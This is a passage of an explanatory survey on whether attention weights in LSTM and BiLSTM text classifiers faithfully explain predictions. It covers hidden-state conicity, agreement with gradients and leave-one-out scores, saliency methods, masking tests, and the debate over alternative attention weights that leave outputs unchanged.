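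Across their data sets, Mohankumar and colleagues found average conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 for an ordinary LSTM. For comparison, they computed the conicity of vectors with random directions. The table shows some of the results.

| Data set | Task | LSTM | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Tweets | Does the tweet report a drug's side effect? | 0.77 | 0.24 |
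| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | Does the hospital record show diabetes? | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Quora | Do two questions mean the same? | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Yelp | Positive or negative review | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| bAbI 3 | Questions about a short story | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The random figures vary mainly because the texts differ in length. Each vector is part of the average it is compared with, and it makes up more of that average in a short text. For n vectors of equal magnitude at right angles to one another, conicity is exactly 1/√n, which is 0.25 for 16 words and 0.025 for 1,600. The LSTM's 0.56 on SNLI is therefore only about twice the chance level, while its 0.61 on hospital records is about 30 times the chance level.

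Mohankumar and colleagues say that the hidden states lie in a narrow cone. This description fits some data sets better than others. A cosine of 0.77 means an angle of about 40° from the average, but 0.43 means about 65°, which leaves a lot of room for states to differ.

Conicity also doesn't account for the output layer, which may respond strongly to small differences. If the score in the example were 20x − 20y instead of 2x − y, the similar states would give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.50 under the two sets of weights. High conicity is therefore a warning that the weights may not matter much, and Mohankumar and colleagues present it as one possible reason attention can be unfaithful. To find out whether the weights matter in a particular network, researchers have to change them and look at the output.

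### Attention on punctuation

Similar hidden states could also explain why attention often goes to punctuation, as it did in the Yelp reviews. In Amazon reviews, Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation made up 10.5% of the text and received 34.0% of the attention. For pairs of Quora questions, the figures were 11.6% and 23.0%. In all three data sets, punctuation received more attention than it would have under equal weights.

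Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context. The LSTM in these experiments reads only forwards, so by the last full stop of a review it has read all the preceding text. In line with this explanation, the share of attention on punctuation fell sharply when they trained a network to keep its hidden states distinct from one another.

But the hidden state at a heavily weighted full stop might instead be so small in magnitude, or so neutral, that it barely affects the output whatever its weight. The attention map would look the same in both cases.

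### Direction and length

Even when hidden states differ clearly, a weight doesn't show which way a state moves the output. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make this visible by rearranging the last step of a two-class classifier. The output layer multiplies the context vector by learned numbers W and adds a constant b. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the result equals a weighted average of separate scores, one for each hidden state:

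W(α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ) + b = α₁(W h₁ + b) + … + αₙ(W hₙ + b)

In the example with different states, the three scores are 2, −1 and −2. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the states contribute 1.6, −0.1 and −0.2 to the total. The second and third words have the same shade on the map, although the third lowers the total twice as much. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the contributions become 0.2, −0.1 and −1.6. The third word is now as dark as the first was before, but it pushes the review towards negative instead of positive.

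A designer could colour each word by its contribution instead of its weight, which would show whether it raises or lowers the score. But the contribution would still belong to a hidden state, so a strongly negative "good" could mean that the state also contains "not". The score also splits into separate contributions only if nothing nonlinear comes between it and the context vector. Otherwise, the effect of one state can depend on the others.

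A hidden state's length also affects how much it adds to the context vector. If two states point the same way, a state of length 5 with a weight of 0.1 adds as much as a state of length 1 with a weight of 0.5. In an LSTM, output gate values near 0 can make a state very short. Even a long state may have no effect if it points in a direction that doesn't change the output layer's score. For instance, if the score is 2x − y, the state (1, 2) adds 0 to it, whatever its attention weight.

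The best evidence about vector length comes from Transformers. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Transformer language model, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector it applied to. Full stops, commas and the marker that separates two paragraphs had very high weights, but their vectors were short, so they generally contributed little. Higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator and a weaker −0.25 for full stops and commas.

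In BERT, common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. The model therefore reduced the influence of common words through their vectors, which a map of the weights doesn't show.

These results may not carry over to LSTMs. A Transformer multiplies each vector by a separate learned matrix before averaging, so it can shorten the vector without changing the attention score. The usual attention layer on an LSTM computes the score from the same hidden state that it averages, so it has less freedom to adjust the score and the vector separately. Finding out whether the full stops in Yelp reviews act as summaries or as fillers would require measuring the hidden states at those positions and their effect on the output.

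### Training does not tie a state to its word

Tutek and Šnajder attribute these problems to the training objective. A classifier is trained to give the right label, which doesn't require the hidden state at "delicious" to represent "delicious". The network can discard information it doesn't need for the label and store the rest at any position, or at all of them, and the forget gates encourage this.

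They estimated the mutual information between word embeddings and hidden states, which is higher when a hidden state contains more information about its word. For common words on five data sets, the estimates ranged from 1.57 to 3.71 in an ordinary BiLSTM. When they added each word's embedding directly to its hidden state, the estimates ranged from 4.35 to 5.47. Adding the embedding makes the score high by construction, and they treat the result as close to the best achievable. The ordinary network scored well below that on every data set.

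Tutek and Šnajder tested what each hidden state contains by giving it all the attention and computing the probability the network would then assign to the predicted class. They used texts the network had classified correctly. With two classes, a neutral state gives about 0.5. The averages with additive attention were 0.89 for short news items, 0.71 for SST sentences and 0.57 for hospital records about anaemia, which average 1,927 words. In one SST sentence, the states at most words, including neutral ones, gave almost the same probability as the final prediction. Information about the predicted class had spread across the whole sentence, so the attention map could highlight nearly any word without the prediction changing.

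The hospital records are different because most states there stayed near neutral, so the choice of weights could matter more. Uncertain predictions may be another exception. Based on individual examples, Tutek and Šnajder believe that information leaks between positions only when the network is confident in its answer. If they are right, dark shading on a word is least informative about that word in maps of confident predictions, which designers often choose as illustrations. They propose adding a second training goal that makes each hidden state preserve its own word.

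## Do the weights agree with other measures of importance?

If a high attention weight means that a word mattered to the output, attention weights should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested this on recurrent text classifiers and mostly found weak agreement. This is evidence against the weights only to the extent that the other measures are reliable, and they have serious faults too.

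### Two measures of a word's importance

The gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in one word. A word cannot become 1% stronger, but its embedding can, if every number in it grows by 1%. Suppose a network gives the review "The food was not good" a probability of 0.300 of being positive, and enlarging the embedding of "not" by 1% lowers this to 0.296. The output has changed by −0.004 for a change of 0.01 in the input, a ratio of −0.4. The gradient is the value this ratio approaches as the change gets smaller and smaller. The importance of the word at position t is then

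gₜ = |∂y / ∂sₜ|

where y is the output and sₜ is a factor, normally 1, that multiplies the word's embedding. Jain and Wallace used this measure in slightly different notation. They dropped the sign, so a word counts as important whether it raises or lowers the output. They also held the attention weights fixed, because they wanted to know what would happen if a word changed slightly but kept the weight that the map shows for it.

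To compute the leave-one-out measure, the researcher deletes a word, runs the network again on the remaining text and records how far the output moves. Jain and Wallace record half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which for two classes is the size of the change in either probability. If deleting "not" raises the positive probability from 0.30 to 0.95, the importance of "not" is 0.65. Deleting a word can also change the attention weights and the hidden states at all the other positions. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, while a single backward pass gives the gradients for every word.

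Kendall's τ compares two rankings by looking at every pair of words. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving out ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The scale runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table gives invented figures for the five-word review.

| Word | Attention weight | Change when deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.01 |
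| food | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| was | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| not | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| good | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both columns. The exceptions are "not" with "good" and "not" with "food", so τ is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. That is higher than most of the values researchers have found for recurrent networks, although the decisive word is only the third darkest in this attention map.

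### Weights on a BiLSTM against gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs with attention on text classification, question answering and language inference. For comparison, they also trained networks with a much simpler encoder, which passes each word's embedding through a small layer separately, so no word's vector contains information about any other word. The attention layer then averages these vectors. The table shows mean values of τ, with a range where the classes differed.

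| Data set | Average words | BiLSTM, gradients | Simple encoder, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
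| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. For the newsgroup posts, the share is only about 55%. With the simple encoder, it is above 80% on most data sets.

Statistical significance is not very informative here because it depends on text length. The average τ was about the same on IMDb and SST, but the correlation was significant for at least 99% of IMDb reviews and just under 60% of SST sentences. A 179-word review has 15,931 pairs of words and a 19-word sentence has 171, so even a weak correlation reaches significance in the longer text.

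Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weak because the recurrent encoder mixes information between positions before the attention layer. Their comparison of encoders supports this but somewhat overstates the contrast. In the simple network, a word can affect the output only through its own vector, so when the attention weights are held fixed, each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor, which builds in some agreement. This is less of a problem for the leave-one-out results, because the weights can change after a word is deleted. In those results, the average τ was also higher for the simple encoder, by about 0.375.

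The Diabetes records are a partial exception. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed better with the other measures for these records and for tweets about drug side effects, and they attribute this to a few words that are almost enough to identify the positive class. If a discharge summary names the disease or its treatment, the network needs little other evidence. The better agreement barely shows in τ, which averaged 0.38 for records in the positive class, the same as for many film reviews. It is clearer when researchers shuffle the weights, which changes the output for these records far more than it does elsewhere.

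### Removing hidden states instead of words

Attention weights apply to hidden states, so it may be unfair to judge them by how well they rank words. Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test of whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states themselves. They set one or more attention weights to zero and scaled up the rest so that they summed to 1 again. Without this rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero, and the output layer would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on.

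Serrano and Smith used hierarchical attention networks and tested only the attention layer for sentences. The networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. For each document, they removed the sentence with the highest weight, then put it back and removed another sentence at random. Removing the top sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one. In the exceptions, the two sentences usually had similar weights. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the weights differed by 0.4.

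The effect on the final decision was smaller still. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the predicted class. In 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed it but removing the random one did not, and in 1% to 3% the reverse was true. The weights therefore contain some information about importance. Still, a reader who takes the darkest sentence to be the reason for a rating would usually be wrong, in the sense that the network would have given the same rating without it. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to repetition, since several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic. The result still surprised them because the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences.

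To deal with repetition, they also removed states one after another, in order of importance, until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there after few removals. Trying every possible subset would give the true minimum, but a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ subsets, so they compared attention with three other rankings:

- a random order
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
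- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

Attention did better than the random order but often much worse than the two gradient-based rankings. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the plain gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than attention did on more than half the texts. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did.

Some of this advantage probably comes from the gradient's sign. An attention weight is never negative, so a sentence that counts against the predicted class can still be at the top of the attention ranking, even though removing it strengthens the prediction. The gradient ranking puts such sentences last. An attention map could therefore do worse on this test even if it correctly showed how much each state affected the output in either direction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge the related limitation that their tests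 count a state as important only if it supports the winning class.

The choice of encoder made a large difference, especially in networks with a single attention layer over all the words. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often stayed the same until most of the states were removed, including many with high weights. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, in which each vector depends on at most two neighbouring words on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. In the Amazon network without an encoder, only 12.4% of reviews required removing more than half the words to change the decision, even with the worst of the four rankings. Attention was then about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. However, accuracy was lower without an encoder, falling on Yelp from 62.3% with the recurrent encoder to 58.2%.

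These results come only from classification. In question answering, Mohankumar and colleagues removed hidden states one by one, starting with those that received the most attention, and found that even an ordinary LSTM changed its answer after only a few removals. The answer is usually a word in the passage, and attention tends to go to that word, so the network can no longer give the answer once that word's hidden state is removed.

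### Noise from unimportant words

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. In the five-word example, swapping the deletion scores of "The" and "was", which differ by only 0.01, would lower τ from 0.6 to 0.4, although no reader cares which of the two matters less. Most pairs in a long review are like this. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore consider τ misleading and use Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves and so depends mostly on the few large ones.

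Pearson's correlation and Kendall's τ can give very different results. Suppose attention and gradients both give half their total to the same word in a text of 100 words and rank the other 99 words independently. Pearson's correlation will be close to 1, because both have the same single peak. But τ will be about 0.02, because it compares the order of every pair of words, and the top word appears in only 99 of the 4,950 pairs. Someone who only wants to know which word mattered most would still get the same answer from attention and gradients.

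For ordinary LSTMs, Mohankumar and colleagues report mean Pearson correlations with gradients of 0.80 on IMDb, 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.71 on SST. These look much stronger than the τ values, especially for 20 Newsgroups. But the correlation was only 0.43 for Amazon reviews, 0.19 for pairs of Quora questions and 0.16 for bAbI 2, so noise in τ cannot explain all the disagreement. Their LSTMs also process text only forwards, so a direct comparison with the BiLSTM figures is unreliable.

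Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection. If unimportant words alone explained attention's weak agreement with the other measures, they argue, the same noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet those two measures correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. SNLI was the exception. They accept that attention may agree with the other measures about the top few words, which their experiment did not test separately.

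Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the comparison with a BiLSTM of the same basic design and five newer importance measures. One of them, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the text. The others use gradients or differences from a neutral input. Attention again agreed weakly with all five, with τ between 0.20 and 0.25 on IMDb and between 0.01 and 0.10 on Quora. Neely and colleagues say that Pearson's correlation gave similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the high figures from Mohankumar and colleagues.

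Their more damaging finding is that the measures often disagree with one another. On IMDb, the five agreed well (τ from 0.56 to 0.94). On SNLI, however, the τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was only 0.25, lower than the 0.32 between attention and DeepLIFT. In a Transformer, agreement was low almost everywhere, except between measures that share much of their method. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, because no measure has been established as the standard and several different rankings may be reasonable for the same prediction. This argument is strong for tasks with two texts but weaker for film reviews read by a BiLSTM, where the other measures largely agree with one another and attention differs from them.

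### Faults in gradients and deletions

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can miss a word whose removal would matter a great deal. This happens when part of the network is saturated, meaning its output has levelled off near a limit. If a review has a score of 8, the logistic function turns it into a probability of 0.9997, and small changes to the score hardly affect the result. Removing a word that contributes 10 would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Saturation in this last step shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order. But gates and tanh functions inside an LSTM can saturate at some positions and not at others, which does change the order. Gradients also tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps, so they may understate an early word's influence through later hidden states.

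Deletion avoids these problems but creates odd texts. Deleting "food" from "The food was not good" leaves "The was not good", which is unlike anything in a normal training set. If the output changes, the missing word may have mattered, or the network may be reacting to the broken grammar.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that training data do not determine how a network responds to inputs unlike any it has seen. Its response depends partly on the random values it started from and on its designers' settings. An importance score based on such inputs therefore partly reflects those values and settings, while people expect it to reflect what the network learned. Hase and colleagues propose including texts with most of the words removed in the training data, which lowered their Transformers'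 accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average.

Recent results on Transformers suggest that the problem can change whether attention appears to beat chance. *ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with text retrieved from elsewhere. It scored attention by a win rate, where roughly 50% is chance level. For Llama 3.2 on language inference, attention scored 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, it scored about 77% with either method. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for LSTMs, so it is unclear how much odd inputs distorted the leave-one-out results of 2019.

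Repetition can also make leave-one-out scores misleading. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Deleting either "great" or "liked" may not change the prediction, because the other word still shows that the review is positive. Both words then get a score near zero. An attention map that highlights both would disagree with these scores but better reflect the evidence in the text.

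### The case for saliency methods

Gradients and deletions are input saliency methods, which score each input word by its effect on the output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone would use attention when these methods exist. They observe that the goal of most papers in the debate is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer, even if it looks odd. They see no good argument for using attention for that purpose.

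Their main reason is that saliency methods usually follow the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle, after the encoder has mixed information from different words. Attention isn't much more convenient either, since a developer can obtain gradients with one line of code and one backward pass. They also find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could show those to the user instead.

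Bastings and Filippova do not recommend a single method. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how much changing a word would affect the output, from saliency proper, which is how much the word as it stands contributed. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the word's embedding measures saliency. Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient over many steps between a neutral input, such as all zeros, and the real text. In the example with a score of 8, some of those steps would fall where the logistic function is still steep. They also concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that deletion produces unfamiliar inputs, and that a list of word scores explains little about a complex network. They still consider the role of attention worth studying and accept that attention could serve other users with other aims.

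The best reply is a test that doesn't treat any saliency method as the standard. Madsen and colleagues took the BiLSTM design and eight of the data sets from *Attention is not Explanation*. They masked the 10% of words that an importance measure ranked highest, trained a new network on the masked texts, and recorded its performance. They then recomputed the scores, masked another 10%, and repeated the process until every word was masked. Each network trains on masked texts, so masks are no longer unfamiliar input. Recomputing the scores also allows "liked" to move to the top of the ranking once "great" has been masked.

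If a measure identifies important words, masking those words should lower performance faster than masking random ones. The table expresses the difference as a percentage. A score of 0 means the measure did no better than random masking, and 100 means performance dropped immediately to the level of fully masked texts.

| Data set | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
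| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDb | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight data sets and is close to the best on IMDb and bAbI 1, but most of its leads are within the margin of error. It is clearly ahead of all three alternatives only on SNLI and clearly behind two of them on SST. Saliency methods are therefore not always more faithful than attention. Integrated gradients, which take about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, were often worse than attention. Attention weights require no extra computation. They also concentrate on fewer words, which Madsen and colleagues expect to make them easier to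 understand.

The scores also cast doubt on τ as a test. Attention had a similar correlation with gradients on SST and on the Diabetes records (τ around 0.4), but masking by attention worked far better on the Diabetes records. This fits the explanation that predictions on those records depend on a few telling words.

The masking test cannot show a developer whether one trained network relied on the shaded words in one review. Each round trains a new network, so the result describes a design and a data set, averaged over thousands of texts. Masking can also reveal the correct label. If "bad" is masked in the negative reviews, any remaining "bad" becomes a sign of a positive one, and performance may rise. Madsen and colleagues say this can make a measure look worse than it is but not better. They advise testing several measures for each task and network before choosing one. Bastings and Filippova's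 objection still applies when a developer wants to explain a single prediction, because a weight on a mixed hidden state does not identify the word responsible for it.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the correlation or removal tests on recurrent encoders. The closest work concerns whether the weights match human judgement. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared the attention weights of a BiLSTM with the words that people had highlighted to explain why one sentence follows from another, and found only a loose relation. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) trained the attention of BiLSTMs to look more plausible.

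Comparing explanations with human highlights cannot replace testing their faithfulness. *ICE* found practically no correlation between an explanation's overlap with human highlights and its faithfulness in three Transformer language models. All the coefficients, for both attention and gradients, were below 0.04 in absolute value.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compares attention weights in Transformers with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much two words jointly contribute to the output. In this preliminary comparison on selected sentences, the raw weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with the Shapley values, while the gradient of the output with respect to each weight correlated more strongly. In 2019, Serrano and Smith had also found this kind of gradient a better guide than the weights to the decisions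 of networks with GRU encoders.

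## Can different weights give the same prediction?

A network gives a negative film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The darkest word on the attention map is "waste", from "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. The new map highlights "was" instead, but the probability is still 0.01, so the first map is not enough to show that "waste" decided the prediction.

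Their argument against attention maps rests on cases like this one and has four steps:

1. If an attention map explains an output, the words with high weights are responsible for that output.
2. If those words are responsible, moving the weight to quite different words should change the output.
3. In recurrent networks, moving the weight often changes almost nothing.
4. The original map therefore has no better claim than the replacement to show why the output arose.

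Experiments can establish how often the output stays the same under different weights, but it is harder to say whether this discredits the original map. In the film review, both maps might reflect the same evidence. The network is a BiLSTM, and its backward half processes "waste" before "was", so the hidden state at "was" may contain information from "waste". The replacement map shows that the network can make the same prediction with its attention on another position, but not that it could do so if the word "waste" were removed.

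### Measuring the difference between outputs and between maps

For the output, Jain and Wallace use the same measure as in their leave-one-out test, the total variation distance (TVD), which for two classes is the change in either probability:

TVD(y, y′) = ½ (|y₁ − y′₁| + |y₂ − y′₂| + …)

For the maps, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each set of weights with the average of the two sets:

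JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m), where m = (α + α′) / 2

KL(α ‖ m) = α₁ ln(α₁/m₁) + … + αₙ ln(αₙ/mₙ)

The divergence is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no word has nonzero weight in both sets. If the weights of a three-word text change from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.31.

The formula does not depend on word order. Moving all the weight from "not" to the next word, "good", gives the same divergence as moving it to a word at the far end of the review. Neighbouring hidden states often share much of their content, so two maps with a high divergence may still draw on similar information.

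### Shuffling the weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace ran the encoder once for each text, then shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times, recomputing the output from the same hidden states each time. They recorded the median change in output, which was 0.006 for the "waste" review.

Shuffling the weights barely changes the output when they are nearly equal. Jain and Wallace therefore plotted the median change in output against the largest weight in each text. In many texts, one word had a large weight and the median change was still tiny. A reader of such a map would attribute the output to a few dark words, although the network would have given nearly the same output with the large weights on almost any other words. A likely reason is that the hidden states are similar to one another, a property Mohankumar and colleagues measured as conicity.

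There were exceptions. Shuffling the weights had a large effect on the output for hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes. It was also hard to shuffle the weights without changing the output for questions about CNN news articles.

The median doesn't show the less common outcomes, since 49 of the 100 shuffles could reverse the decision without affecting the median. It also makes confident predictions look more stable than uncertain ones. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 requires the score that enters the logistic function to increase by 0.70, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 requires an increase of only 0.04. The network's score for the "waste" review could therefore have changed considerably even though the median change in its prediction was small.

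### Searching for the most different map

Random shuffling shows only the typical effect of changing the weights, so Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output practically unchanged. For each text, an optimisation program adjusted several sets of weights at once. It maximised their differences from the original and from one another, while penalising any change in the output beyond a limit. The limit was a TVD of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small changes in the probabilities of many possible answers can add up.

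For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. The alternatives tended to be somewhat closer to the originals when a single word had a high weight, but the relationship was weak. The diabetes records again differed by class. The search found only similar weights for records classified as positive, but very different ones for records classified as negative. This makes sense, because a record without diabetes has no telling word that the attention layer must pick out.

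Some alternative weights are less odd than their divergence from the original weights suggests. One test question is "Where is Sandra?", and the text is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." The alternative weights changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternatives in the published question-answering examples select another occurrence of the correct word. The network can get "garden" from either sentence, but the new map is still misleading about the evidence because only the second sentence is about Sandra.

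### An explanation or the only explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that an attention map offers an explanation, but not necessarily the only one. They are also not surprised that alternatives exist, because a binary classifier reduces each text to a single number. An average IMDb review has 179 hidden states, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result.

Simple arithmetic shows that different weights can give the same prediction, but it also shows why the distance between the attention maps matters. In a simple two-class network, each hidden state has its own score, and the attention layer takes a weighted average of these scores. Suppose a three-word review has attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows how far the first weight can move if the predicted probability may change by at most 0.01.

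| Scores of the three hidden states | Original probability | Possible weight on the first word |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 1.1, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.08 to 1.00 |

Both cases have infinitely many alternatives. In the first row, they all put most of the weight on the first word, so a reader would draw the same conclusion from any of them. In the second row, nearly all the weight can move to the last word. The existence of alternatives is therefore not an argument against a map unless at least one is very different from it. Jain and Wallace searched for very different alternatives, so this objection does not refute their results.

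How much alternative weights matter also depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, like a person's account of a past decision, a second account does not make the first one worthless. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that uniqueness is a well-defined requirement for that purpose. Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several good explanations, but they think a model should then highlight all of them. In a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recall that Jain replied at the time that there may be several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

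### Weights the network did not compute

Wiegreffe and Pinter also object to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a layer trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace disconnected that layer and inserted new weights separately for each text, without showing that a trained network could compute all these weights itself. They acknowledge that the attention layer might assign their alternatives a very low probability. *Is Attention Explanation?*, an overview of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), cites a harsher judgement from Ju and colleagues, who consider the manipulation meaningless because the result no longer counts as a trained model.

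Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore compared networks that compute their own weights. They used the BiLSTM design and six of the classification data sets from Jain and Wallace's study. Before training any network to produce different maps, they checked whether these tasks need attention and how much the weights vary between ordinary training runs.

### Equal weights and repeated training

To find out whether attention was needed, they trained a second version of each network that gave every position equal weight. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of positive texts the network finds and the share of its positive answers that are right.

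| Data set | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Attention made almost no difference on the news articles and newsgroup posts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both data sets, arguing that attention cannot be an explanation if the network doesn't need it. They considered SST borderline and kept it.

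A network that can do without attention will naturally tolerate shuffled weights, which weakens Jain and Wallace's experiments as a general case against attention. On either view, though, attention maps of a newsgroup classifier explain very little. The comparison shows only that a network of this design can learn the task without attention, but a particular network trained with attention may have come to depend on it.

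Training starts from random values, so two runs of the same design produce different networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained each network with eight random seeds and compared the attention weights. The weights were surprisingly similar from run to run on SST, but varied a lot for diabetes records in the negative class. Finding very different alternative weights for those records is therefore less remarkable, since ordinary retraining also produces different ones.

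Whether this variation counts for or against attention is debatable. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat it as a baseline for judging Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. But someone who retrains a medical classifier and gets the same answers with different maps has good reason to doubt that either map shows why the classifier predicts diabetes. Both maps could still be faithful if the two networks rely on different parts of the patient's record, but comparing maps across seeds cannot show whether they do.

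### A network trained to attend elsewhere

The main experiment trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an ordinary one while giving its attention to different positions. For each text, training minimises

TVD(yₐ, y_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network and b the ordinary one. The number λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this has to work for all texts with a single set of learned parameters, and the new network computes its own weights.

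The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the ordinary network's weights on unseen texts, with F1 in brackets. For the middle column, Wiegreffe and Pinter chose the network that performed best among those with an average divergence above 0.4.

| Data set | λ = 0 | Best network above 0.4 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.10 (0.779) | 0.41 (0.775) | 0.65 (0.690) |
| Anaemia | 0.06 (0.936) | 0.48 (0.942) | 0.58 (0.938) |
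| SST | 0.08 (0.816) | 0.51 (0.823) | 0.62 (0.815) |
| IMDb | 0.04 (0.906) | 0.41 (0.906) | 0.62 (0.905) |

On three of the four data sets, networks with very different attention perform about as well as the ordinary ones, even when the divergence is close to its maximum. Their outputs for individual texts are also close to the originals. On IMDb, the average change in probability was 0.011 when the networks were not trained to have different attention, 0.014 at a divergence of 0.41 and 0.022 at 0.62. The exception is the diabetes records, where F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.65, below the 0.706 of the network with equal weights. Attention had also helped most on this data set.

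Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they argue that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how easy it is. Searching separately for each text, they say, changes the weights more for a given change in output. In the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method moved all the weight to one arbitrary word, while the trained network still gave several words weights above 0.1. Both outputs were above 0.998, like the original.

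The example is a fair illustration, but the IMDb averages are less reassuring. A divergence of 0.62 with no real loss of performance is enough to make most maps misleading if they are read as unique explanations. In 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe also offered a second interpretation of the curves that had seemed to favour attention. The differences in output are small throughout and the variation between random seeds is high, which would count against using the weights as faithful explanations.

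### Handing the weights to a simpler network

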